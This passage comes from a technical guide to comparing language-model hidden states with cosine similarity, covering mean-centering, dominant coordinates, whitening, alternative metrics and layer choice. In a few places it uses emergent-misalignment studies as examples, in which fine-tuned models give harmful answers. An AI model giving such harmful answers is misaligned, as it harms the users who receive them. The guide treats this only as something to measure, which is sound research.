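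Centering also makes cosine depend on the lengths of the original vectors. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (14, 1.4, 0) point in the same direction, so their raw cosine is 1. Subtracting (10, 0, 0) from both lowers it to 0.33. In the Gemma-3 model described earlier, whose hidden states vary widely in length, centering could mostly separate prompts with longer vectors from those with shorter ones.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing and subtracting the mean, as Liu and Shu did, prevents longer vectors from having more influence on the mean. But length can carry information. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), the size of the changes in hidden states across tokens and layers predicted correct answers from Qwen3 reasoning models much better than the direction of the states did. In some models not built for general reasoning, direction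 did as well or better.

Scaling first can also destroy a relationship that centering first would keep. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) took the dot product of a fixed vector with each unembedding vector, which a model uses to score a possible next token. Scaling the unembedding vectors to equal length left almost no correlation between the old and new dot products. When the researchers centered the vectors before scaling, the correlation stayed strong.

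### Which mean to subtract

The mean defines what counts as typical, and the centered cosine compares how two items differ from that mean. In the table, "training split" refers to the items used to develop the analysis, not the held-out test items or the fine-tuning data.

| Mean of | Question that the centered cosine answers | What the subtraction removes |
|---|---|---|
| All items in the study | Do two items differ from the study's average in the same way? | Whatever the items share, including the task format |
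| The training split only | Do new items differ from the training average in the same way? | Whatever the training items share |
| A neutral corpus | Do two items differ from ordinary text in the same way? | Whatever most text shares, but not the study's own format or topic |
| Each condition's own items | Do two items differ from their own condition's average in the same way? | Every average difference between conditions |

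The mean of all items is the simplest choice for an all-pairs design with a fixed set of items, but it depends on the mix of items. If 80 of 100 prompts are requests for medical advice, the mean lies close to the medical prompts, and adding 200 coding prompts would change the similarity of every pair of medical prompts.

A mean computed from a neutral corpus doesn't have this problem, and it can be reused in several studies. But if every prompt in a study uses the same chat template and the corpus is plain text, the template's effect remains in every centered vector and the cosines may stay high. Computing the mean from ordinary questions in that template would remove this effect.

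Subtracting each condition's own mean is suitable when differences between conditions are a nuisance, but it is a poor choice when the study is about those differences. Suppose a researcher asks whether prompts that request harmful advice are closer to the fine-tuning data than harmless prompts are. Centering the two groups separately gives both an average of zero, which removes any difference between their averages.

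*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) shows how much the choice of mean can matter. The study followed Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post, for two months. At each observation, Kopteva turned the posts into vectors with a small sentence encoder and averaged them in three groups by age, such as posts from the last two hours. When she subtracted the two-month mean, the similarity between a group's average and the same group's average three to four days later was about 0.185. When she subtracted separate means for April and May, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.09, so more than half of the apparent persistence was a difference between the two months. That difference is signal if the question is about lasting themes and nuisance if it is about short-term memory.

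### When the mean includes test items

Prompts held out to test a prediction shouldn't contribute to the mean. Suppose the mean covers n items, including a test item x. Compared with centering on the other n − 1 items, this leaves the direction of x unchanged but shifts every other item away from x by 1/n of x's offset from the mean of the others, which generally lowers their cosine with x. With 18 items, the number of instructions in Kwon and colleagues' misalignment experiment, the shift is about 6% of that offset.

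Computing the mean on the test items is a milder leak than choosing a layer by its correlation with behavior, because the mean contains no behavior scores. But it makes each item's score depend on the other test items, which a safety team screening one new prompt wouldn't have. Computing the mean on the training split and keeping it fixed avoids this problem. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, a study of how models answer questions about named people, Shu (2026) computed the mean and the directions of interest on one set of names and tested the directions on others.

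### Ways centering can go wrong

An analyst who scores prompts by cosine similarity to a reference vector, such as the fine-tuning centroid, can't also use that vector as the mean. Subtracting the vector from itself leaves a vector of zeros, and the cosine formula would then divide by its length, which is 0.

If the mean is computed over the fine-tuning examples and evaluation prompts together, the centered reference (the fine-tuning centroid minus that mean) points directly away from the average evaluation prompt, however many of each there are. For example, when there are far more fine-tuning examples than prompts, the pooled mean almost coincides with the fine-tuning centroid. If that centroid is at (0, 0) and three prompts are at (1, 0), (7, 3) and (4, −3), the average prompt is at (4, 0) and the centered reference points along (−1, 0). The prompts' cosines with the reference are then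 about −1, −0.92 and −0.80, so the first prompt gets the lowest score even though it is by far the closest to the fine-tuning data. Computing the mean from a neutral corpus or a separate set of evaluation prompts avoids this problem.

Centering a small set on its own mean forces the average cosine to be negative. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives a short proof. The n centered vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

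0 = (sum of the squared lengths) + (sum of the dot products over all ordered pairs)

If all n centered vectors have length L, their squared lengths add up to nL². The n(n − 1) dot products must then add up to −nL², so the average cosine is −1/(n − 1). This is −0.25 for five vectors and about −0.02 for 50. The result holds for any vectors whose lengths are equal after centering. If the lengths differ, the proof still determines the average dot product but not the average cosine.

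Some theories of neural networks predict that the average vectors of n categories will spread out symmetrically, with a cosine of −1/(n − 1) between each pair. Abrahao reported average cosines near that value as evidence of this arrangement, but withdrew the claim because centering alone produces them. Kopteva centered the vectors for three age groups on the average of all posts in the same observation and found that they were 120.0° apart on average. This matches the cosine of −0.5 that the formula gives for three vectors, and Kopteva treats it as a baseline rather than a finding.

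Outliers can also distort the mean. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, where an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 20, the first tokens alone add a vector of length 152 to the mean. Subtracting the mean gives every ordinary token's vector the same large component in the opposite direction. Two ordinary tokens whose vectors were at right angles to each other and to the first token's vector then have a cosine of about 152²/(152² + 20²) = 0.98. Centering has then added the kind of shared similarity it is meant to remove, so outlying vectors have to be identified before centering.

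Software may offer Pearson correlation as a centered version of cosine. For two hidden states, it subtracts a single number from every entry of each vector, the average of that vector's own entries. This doesn't remove the component that different texts share. The correlation is 0.979 between q and p and 0.984 between q and s, almost the same as the raw cosines and in the same order.

Pearson correlation does remove the shared vector when it is computed across texts. Holmström and colleagues, for example, tested a metric that correlates each neuron's values on sentences in one language with its values on their translations, where a neuron is one entry of the hidden state. This subtracts each neuron's average over the sentences, and so removes the shared vector. Researchers who report a Pearson correlation therefore need to state whether they average over texts or over the entries of one vector.

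### Similarities before and after centering

Subtracting the mean can greatly reduce cosine similarity. In Kopteva's data, the average embeddings of the same age group in consecutive observations, usually about six hours apart, had a cosine of about 0.96. Subtracting the two-month mean lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39, and subtracting separate monthly means lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.32. The raw value is high partly because each average pools up to 250 posts. These are sentence embeddings of posts, not hidden states of the agents that wrote them, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what to expect in a large language model.

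*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the same kind of change inside a language model. The researchers grouped the activations at layer 6 of Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the clusters' centers. The average cosine was 0.362 before centering and 0.002 after. For DinoV2, a vision model, the average fell from 0.298 to −0.001. The centered values are consistent with an even spread around the origin, as the researchers say, but they are weak evidence for it because centering pushes the average toward zero almost regardless of how the vectors are arranged, as Abrahao proved. The drop does show that the shared component accounted for nearly all of the average similarity.

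*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, measured distances between prompts at each layer for meaningful, unrelated and random-token prompts. Raw Euclidean distance generally grew with depth for all three kinds, mainly because the vectors got longer. Differences in topic became visible with centered cosine distance, which both subtracts the mean and ignores vector length. Subtracting the same vector from two hidden states doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them, so centering alone can't explain why only one measure showed topics. Some or all of the improvement may come from ignoring length.

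A high raw cosine can also hide a real difference. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the hidden states of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. After training on 2,000 logic examples, the raw cosine at layer 22 was still 0.960. Chopra also compared the hidden states using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks them into a small number of active features. The cosine between the feature vectors was only 0.557.

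The autoencoder was trained on the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately, so part of that drop could come from the autoencoder itself. But a similarity of 0.960 isn't strong evidence of stability either. If unrelated texts in the same model and layer also average 0.96, a shared vector plus unrelated offsets would be expected to give the same value.

Centering sometimes makes little difference. Holmström and colleagues also measured how often each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine belong to other languages. Subtracting the mean over all tokens changed this metric by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models, even though some had random-pair cosines of 0.99. This is probably because a token's nearest neighbors among 100,000 have offsets from the mean that match its own in both length and direction, so distance and angle pick out similar sets. Analyses that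 use the whole range of similarities, as RSA does, are more sensitive to centering. Schiekiera and colleagues got better predictions on average with centering.

Similarity can also depend on text length after centering. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and encoded them with DeBERTa. Raw similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. After centering, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. The overall mean is close to the vectors for medium-length texts, while very short texts share one direction away from it and very long texts share another. An analyst who centers prompts of mixed lengths may therefore find clusters that reflect only word count.

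### When the shared component is the signal

Centering is the wrong operation if the behavior depends on how close an item is to the mean. Liu and Shu found a clear example in data from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some people wrote short stories on their own and others first saw an idea from an AI. In the raw cosines of three encoders, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than stories by people who wrote on their own. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean of all stories and rescaled the vectors to length 1, the same stories appeared 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike.

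The AI-assisted stories had been more alike because they were more typical, which put them closer to the overall mean. Their centered vectors were therefore short, and the directions of those vectors depended largely on chance. Rescaling gave these vectors the same weight as the longer, more distinctive vectors of the other stories. Two thirds of the overall mean came from conditions with AI ideas, which made the problem worse. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its condition, a measure that centering can't change, the original effect returned at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

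The same could happen in a study of emergent misalignment, since Li and colleagues relate harmful answers to distance from the fine-tuning data. When the shared vector is large, raw cosine with the centroid ranks prompts roughly by that distance. Centered cosine instead tests whether prompts get more harmful answers when they differ from the average prompt in the same direction as the fine-tuning data does. A prompt could lie far beyond the centroid in that direction and still have a centered cosine of 1. An analyst who expects distance to matter therefore has a good reason not to center, even if all the raw cosines are close to 1.

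A component shared by several conditions can also influence what the model does. Shu gave three small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and then asked about one of the two people. Part of the hidden state reflected how the two colors were combined, and 82% to 94% of that part's strength was the same whichever person Shu asked about. Shu removed this shared component and put back a version learned from other names. In all three models, this brought the preference between the possible answers closer to its original value than using a random direction or reversing the sign did. Centering each pair of facts on its average over the two questions would have deleted this component, even though it affects the answer.

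When raw and centered similarities give results with opposite signs, Liu and Shu advise reporting both and finding out why the signs differ before choosing one. A good first check is to compare the lengths of the centered vectors between groups. If one group's vectors are much shorter, its members are close to the mean, and their centered cosines are the least reliable in the analysis.

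## Correcting for dominant directions or changing the metric

Subtracting the mean removes what all hidden states share, but it doesn't change how much they vary in each direction. If one coordinate (one entry of the hidden state) varies far more than the others, it can still determine which prompts look similar. Some analysts therefore rescale or remove dominant directions, or replace cosine with a metric that limits their influence. These corrections often bring similarities closer to human judgments. Whether they help predict a model's behavior is much less clear, because the model may rely on the directions they suppress.

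### How a few coordinates decide a cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, demonstrated the problem by splitting cosine into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each term in the cosine similarity is the contribution of one coordinate. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose hidden states all have 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97%. They called these coordinates rogue dimensions.

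Centering solves this problem if a rogue dimension is nearly constant, but not if it varies widely from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much the rogue dimensions controlled the differences between pairs by deleting them and calculating how much of the variance in the original cosines the new cosines explained. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% with one coordinate deleted. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one deleted and 23% with three deleted. For Word2Vec, an older type of word vector that ignores context, they explained 99.8% with one deleted.

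The rogue dimensions often reflected trivial properties, such as whether a token was a period or came first in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' next-token predictions.

Timkey and van Schijndel then compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings. Centering each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation worked best, and improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centering alone did not help substantially in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still dominated the cosines. After the correction, late layers did about as well as middle ones, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers lose information about word meaning.

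Newer models can be just as uneven. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, even after centering. They attribute this to massive activations. Leaving out the first token reduced that direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. Using only the last token of each prompt may therefore avoid the problem in one model but leave a serious one in another. Finding out requires measuring the variance of the vectors that the analysis will compare.

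### Four kinds of correction

Suppose an analyst has the hidden states of n items, each with d coordinates, and μ is their mean.

Standardizing treats each coordinate j separately:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of that coordinate over the items. Every coordinate then has the same variance. But a dominant direction can be spread over many coordinates. If all the coordinates rise and fall together by the same amount, they all have the same standard deviation, and dividing by it changes only the scale.

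Removing principal components can deal with that case. The first principal component is the direction along which the centered vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. The procedure that Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed in *All-but-the-Top* subtracts the mean and then removes the first k components u₁ to uₖ:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ [uᵢ · (x − μ)] uᵢ

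Mu and Viswanath's printed algorithm computes uᵢ · x instead of uᵢ · (x − μ). This leaves the same unwanted vector in every item unless the mean is at right angles to the removed components, so using uᵢ · (x − μ) is safer. They worked with 300-dimensional word vectors and suggested setting k to about d/100, where d is the number of dimensions. The components they removed largely encoded how common a word is, and removing them raised agreement with human ratings on seven word-similarity datasets by 2.3% on average.

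Whitening goes further and gives every direction equal variance. It starts from the covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and breaks it down as

C = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal entries of Λ are the variances along them. The whitened vector is

z = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

so each component is divided by its own standard deviation. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes whitening with an optional reduction in the number of dimensions.

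Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, tested whitening on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Whitening raised the average Spearman correlation for BERT from 0.630 to 0.678. On one dataset, SICK, it lowered the correlation in all four models they tested, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The average hardly changed (0.716 to 0.717) for LaBSE, a model already trained to place translations close together.

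The fourth option leaves the vectors alone and changes the metric. Cosine and Euclidean distance multiply or square coordinates, which gives large values extra weight. Manhattan distance, also called L1, adds up the absolute differences instead:

L1(a, b) = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Canberra distance divides each absolute difference |aᵢ − bᵢ| by |aᵢ| + |bᵢ|, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1. A rank-based metric replaces each entry with its rank within its own vector, then correlates the two sets of ranks. The largest entry in a vector therefore gets the same rank whether its value is 50 or 5,000.

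### A numerical example

Take three hidden states, already centered on the mean of a larger set:

q = (8, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2)

p = (−6, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2)

s = (9, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2)

In the larger set, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a standard deviation of 10 while the others have a standard deviation of 1. So the first principal component is the first coordinate, and whitening gives the same result as standardizing.

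| Comparison | q and p | q and s | Closer to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine after centering | −0.65 | 0.76 | s |
| Cosine after standardizing or whitening | 0.91 | −0.87 | p |
| Cosine after removing one component | 1 | −1 | p |
| Rank correlation | 0.14 | −0.14 | p |
| Manhattan distance | 14 | 13 | s |

The last five coordinates of q and p are identical, while those of s have the opposite signs. Yet the centered cosine between q and s is 0.76, because the first coordinate contributes 0.88 and the other five together contribute −0.12. Under Manhattan distance, p and s are nearly tied, but s is still closer to q.

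We can't tell from the arithmetic which order is right, because that depends on which coordinates determine the model's answers. The corrections uncover the real similarity if the last five do, but remove it if the first one does.

### How many items each correction needs

| Correction | Free settings | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing | Items used for the means and standard deviations | About 50 for 10% accuracy, 200 for 5% |
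| Removing components | Those items, and k | Dozens for a very dominant component, many more for weaker ones |
| Whitening | Those items, the number of components kept, the amount of regularization | Several times d, or regularization |
| Rank or L1 metric | The metric, and whether to center first | Only the two being compared |

The figures for standardizing come from the standard error of an estimated standard deviation, which is roughly 1/√(2n) of its value for n items if the coordinate is normally distributed. Coordinates with rare extreme values need more items to reach the same precision.

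For component removal, the number depends on how dominant the component is. If a component holds a share w of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over many directions, the angle θ between the estimated and the true component is given roughly by

tan²θ ≈ (1 − w) / (nw)

With 50 items, the estimated direction of a component is off by about 3 degrees if the component accounts for 90% of the variance, and by about 32 degrees if it accounts for 5%. In the 5% case, even 1,000 items only reduce the error to about 8 degrees. Removing a badly estimated component also removes some of the variation along other directions. The number of items also limits how many components can be estimated, because n centered items vary in at most n − 1 directions. The d/100 rule would remove about 41 components from a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. The 18 instructions in Kwon and colleagues' misalignment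 experiment span only 17 directions after centering, so if the components were computed from those instructions, the rule would turn every vector into zeros.

Whitening needs the most data. With no more items than dimensions, some of the estimated variances are zero, and the formula divides by their square roots. Dropping those directions avoids dividing by zero, but if the n centered items vary in all n − 1 directions, as they almost always do, every pair then gets the same cosine of −1/(n − 1), regardless of what the texts contain. For 18 items that is −0.059. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result for comparisons between two networks. A measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as items, provided the items are linearly independent.

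Whitening is unreliable when there are only slightly more items than dimensions. Suppose the true variances are all equal and an analyst estimates them from 5,000 items in 4,096 dimensions. By a standard result on random matrices, the estimates will range from about 0.009 to 3.6 times the true value, so whitening will stretch some directions 20 times as much as others from sampling error alone. With ten times as many items as dimensions, that factor falls to about 2.

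Regularization reduces this error by blending the estimated covariance matrix with a more stable one, S:

C′ = (1 − ζ) C + ζS

Here ζ is a number between 0 and 1. S can be estimated from a much larger sample, or it can be a multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps every variance above a minimum. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, simulated 700 points in 768 dimensions and found that blending in a covariance matrix from a larger sample made their measure of anisotropy far more stable. This method requires choosing ζ, which controls how strongly low-variance directions are amplified.

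### When another metric beats cosine

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the broadest comparison of metrics. It tests 19 metrics without adjustable parameters on 19 encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with 7 billion parameters. Parupudi used each metric to score sentence pairs from seven datasets, which cover similarity ratings, paraphrases and logical inference, then computed the Spearman correlation between these scores and the human labels.

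The best alternative to cosine improved the average correlation by only 0.001 on the ten encoders whose variance was spread evenly. It gained 0.055 on the nine uneven ones, where cosine averaged just 0.324.

| Metric | Average gain over cosine, uneven encoders |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.053 |
| Canberra | 0.051 |
| Bray–Curtis, a normalized L1 distance | 0.039 |
| Fractional distance (p = 0.5) | 0.034 |
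| Manhattan | 0.028 |
| Euclidean | −0.006 |

Rank correlation alone accounts for nearly all of the gain, which matters because choosing the best of many metrics after seeing the scores would inflate it. The gain hardly changed when Parupudi first scaled every vector to length 1, so it doesn't come from vector length.

The share of total variance held by the single most variable coordinate predicted most of the differences between encoders in how much they gained from metrics other than cosine. Its rank correlation with the gain was 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. Whether an encoder was trained for use with cosine predicted the gain less reliably. Other metrics helped E5-Mistral, which had this training but has unevenly spread variance, and did not help multilingual BERT, which had no such training but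 has evenly spread variance.

Parupudi then removed the top principal components to test whether they caused the problem. On the uneven encoders, removing one component cut the advantage of the best alternative by 38% and raised cosine's correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.364. Removing ten cut the advantage by 87% and raised the correlation to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%. On the evenly spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, which suggests that those components carried useful information.

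This is good evidence that dominant directions make cosine agree less with human judgments of meaning. But the cosine baseline used uncentered vectors, so ordinary mean subtraction might have produced some of the 0.055. More importantly, the target was human labels rather than model behavior. The same is true of the tests by Timkey and van Schijndel, Huang and colleagues, and Mu and Viswanath on word similarity. Two requests can mean nearly the same to a human rater and still get different answers from a model, for example because their formats differ.

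### Evidence that models use their dominant directions

Dominant coordinates can encode the model's answer. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five classification tasks, then classified held-out examples using only the most variable coordinate and a threshold set on training data. For GPT-2, average performance fell only from 81.9 to 79.7, so deleting that coordinate would remove a nearly sufficient predictor of the model's output. For BERT, performance fell from 83.6 to 69.4, so the finding doesn't hold for every model.

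Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, tested how models perform without such coordinates. In each model's last layer, they found between 4 and 38 coordinates that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text passages. Setting these coordinates to zero lowered next-token accuracy by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points in six of eight models, including a drop from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other two models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost less than half a point. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates lowered accuracy by no more than 0.1 points in any model. In most of the models, the extreme coordinates raised the scores of common words such as "the", which are often good guesses for the next token.

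Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and gave the models exam questions in 57 subjects. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 73% to 22%. Picking the worst of thousands of coordinates on 50 questions per subject exaggerates the drop somewhat, but a fall of 51 points is too large to be due to chance. Coordinates with large values also tracked the topic. In Gemma 2 2B, one of them responded strongly to words such as "biology" and "Krebs" in a biology question and to mathematical terms in mathematics questions.

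These experiments are weaker evidence against correction than they seem, because setting a coordinate to zero removes its average value as well as its variation. A coordinate that is always close to 50 could be essential to the model's calculations and still be useless for telling prompts apart. The relevant question for a similarity analysis is whether the variation matters.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, removed the variation along dominant directions but kept the mean. In the last layer of GPT-2, two directions hold 90% of the variance, and removing the variation along them had almost no effect on next-token prediction. Moving the hidden state a fixed distance along the eight most variable directions also changed the output only about a fifth as much as moving it the same distance in random directions. These results support removing dominant directions in that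 layer. But in the last layers of Pythia-70m and three Qwen models, where the variance is spread across more directions, the most variable directions were roughly the ones that mattered for prediction. Removing them would probably discard useful information, as it did for Parupudi's encoders with evenly spread variance.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a comparison of prompts, using eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda set aside the direction that directly raises the predicted token's score, then found the directions along which prompts differed most. Perturbing these directions changed the output immediately and often changed how the model framed its answer. Perturbing the next most variable group of directions affected the output only several tokens later. Removing the top components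 of a set of prompts could therefore delete differences that shape the answer.

Training experiments give similar but less relevant evidence. Rudman and Eickhoff trained three models to have either more even or less even variance, and less even variance improved performance on most of the nine tasks. The training changes the model itself, so these results don't show that rescaling the vectors afterwards does harm.

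### Small directions can matter too

Even if dominant directions shouldn't be corrected for, cosine may still give some directions the wrong weight. The unembedding, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token, amplifies some directions of that state much more than others. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5% of directions that it amplifies least in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models and replaced the hidden state's values along them with their average. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

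Xu's explanation is that the most likely words differ along these directions. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a tiny change in the relative scores of "cup" and "glass" can change which one is predicted, while a large change in the scores of unlikely words has no effect. Two hidden states with a cosine similarity close to 1 can therefore lead to different predictions. However, the probabilities changed more than they did under the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

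Xu ranked directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, while whitening rescales them by how much the hidden states vary along them. A direction can be low on one measure and high on the other, so Xu's result isn't an argument for whitening. Xu also didn't test any similarity measure.

Whitening also amplifies noise along with any small signal. Suppose that the differences relevant to behavior lie in 10 of 4,096 directions, and that those ten account for half the variance. Two prompts that match in those ten and are unrelated in the rest have an expected centered cosine of about 0.5. After whitening, the ten directions count for only 10/4,096 of the total, and the expected cosine falls to about 0.002. Unrelated prompts typically get cosines of about 0.016 above or below zero by chance, so the match can no longer be distinguished from chance. Kornblith and colleagues give another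 reason to keep the original scale. They found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large components, so the relative size of directions is not arbitrary.

### Which settings can be fixed in advance

An analyst can choose the items used to estimate means, variances and components without looking at behavior. A neutral corpus, run through the same model, layer, token position and prompt template, is a good choice. It also solves the small-sample problem, because someone with only 18 instructions can estimate a covariance matrix from 50,000 other texts.

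A variance threshold can also be chosen without looking at the outcomes. Rudman and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. Parupudi calls an encoder uneven if one coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. This test is stricter for wide models, because 1% is about 41 times the average share with 4,096 coordinates but only about 8 times with 768. An analyst could also remove every principal component that holds more than, say, 10% of the variance in the neutral corpus. The number removed may then differ between layers, so a sudden jump in a plot of results by layer could come from the threshold.

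The number of components k is more often tuned. Mu and Viswanath say that the best value depends on both the vectors and the task. Timkey and van Schijndel followed the d/100 rule and removed seven components. This gave poor results in the last layer of RoBERTa, where removing only one worked better. In the last layer of GPT-2, no value of k helped significantly. The regularization strength ζ and the number of whitened components to keep can be tuned in the same way. An analyst who tries 19 metrics and reports the best one has also tuned the analysis, even if none of the metrics has any settings.

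If no coordinate or component dominates, there is little reason to replace cosine similarity. If one does, standardizing with statistics from a neutral corpus is a reasonable correction to specify in advance, because it needs few items and doesn't require choosing k, the number of components to remove. The uncorrected result should be reported alongside the corrected one. If the two disagree, the analyst can check on development data whether the dominant direction predicts the behavior by itself, which would mean the correction is removing signal.

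## Choosing the layer

In a model with 32 layers, two prompts have 33 cosine similarities, one between their embeddings and one after each layer. These similarities can differ widely, and so can their correlations with behavior. An analyst who reports a single number has to choose a layer or combine several.

### Why similarity changes with depth

The hidden state after the first layer is the token's embedding plus that layer's output, so it still mostly reflects which token is at that position. The last token of a chat template is the same for every prompt, so early hidden states at that position are nearly identical across prompts. Differences between prompts build up as attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

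The model converts its final hidden state into scores for the next token, so the last layers have to arrange hidden states by the predicted next token. A request for a poem and a request for tax advice may both lead to an answer that starts with "Here", and their final hidden states can be similar for that reason alone.

The middle layers depend less on the exact words of the input or output. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes multilingual models in which correlations between languages rose until about three quarters of the depth and then fell. It associates the first and last layers with language-specific processing and the middle layers with more conceptual content.

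### Middle layers and meaning tasks

The main evidence for middle layers comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested every layer's output as a text embedding on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks covered classification, sentence similarity, clustering, reranking search results and classifying pairs of texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

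Some of this advantage comes from comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed one. If all layers of a 24-layer model were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, at least one of the other 23 would beat the final layer 96% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16%, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps.

The reason the middle layers do best is less clear. Skean and colleagues point to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from those before it. In four vision models trained in other ways, performance kept improving up to the last layer, while in an autoregressive one it peaked in the middle. But BERT, which learns to fill in masked words, also did best at an intermediate layer, so autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation.

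Some tasks test whether hidden states group texts the way people do, for example by topic or sentiment. A layer that does well on them may not be the best one for predicting what the model will do. Late layers may work better when the behavior is a single token, such as a rating, because they prepare that token. When the behavior unfolds over a long answer, late layers may mostly reflect the answer's first word.

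As an example of the first case, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked Gemma 4 12B to rate a whistleblower's motives from 1 to 6 and read the hidden state just before the rating. For three of the four motives, the usable layers ran from layer 27 or 33 to layer 45, the last one they stored. For the fourth, duty, layers 15 and 18 were also usable.

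### Six selection rules

| Rule | What the analyst looks at | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction of depth | The number of layers | Outcome-blind |
| Average over a preset band | The number of layers | Outcome-blind |
| Label-free statistic | Hidden states | Outcome-blind |
| Best layer on a separate labeled task | Hidden states and labels for other data | Outcome-blind |
| Largest effect of an intervention | Behavior after changing each layer | Tuned |
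| Best correlation with the outcome | The behavior to be predicted | Tuned |

The first four are outcome-blind only if the analyst settles on the fraction, band, statistic or task before seeing the results.

### Fixed fractions and bands

A fixed fraction of the depth, such as the 75% that Cai and colleagues used, takes no computation to choose and is easy to preregister, but no fraction suits every model and behavior. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained small classifiers on each layer's hidden states to detect incorrect answers. The best layer was consistently intermediate, but its position varied substantially between datasets and models. In the word-association study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the peaks were at about 30% and 72% of the depth under different settings. A null result at one preset layer is therefore weak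 evidence that no relationship exists.

Averaging over a band of layers, such as the middle third, makes the result less dependent on one layer, but it dilutes an effect that only a few layers show. Averaging the similarities is usually better than averaging the hidden states, because the layers with the longest vectors would dominate an average of hidden states.

Similarities also need a common scale before they are averaged across layers. Suppose the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts in one layer and 0.01 in another, and are unrelated between the two. Their average has a correlation of 0.995 with the first layer's cosines and only 0.10 with the second's, so using it is nearly the same as using the first layer alone. Standardizing the similarities within each layer before averaging gives both layers equal weight. The analyst can also compute the correlation with behavior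 in each layer and average the correlations.

An average near zero across layers can hide strong positive and negative values that cancel out. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, compared directions associated with three kinds of misaligned behavior and found that their cosines, averaged over all layers, were close to zero. They also plotted the cosines layer by layer and found low values throughout, which rules out cancellation.

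### Label-free statistics

A label-free statistic describes the hidden states themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, proposed dispersion, the average cosine distance between all pairs of N texts:

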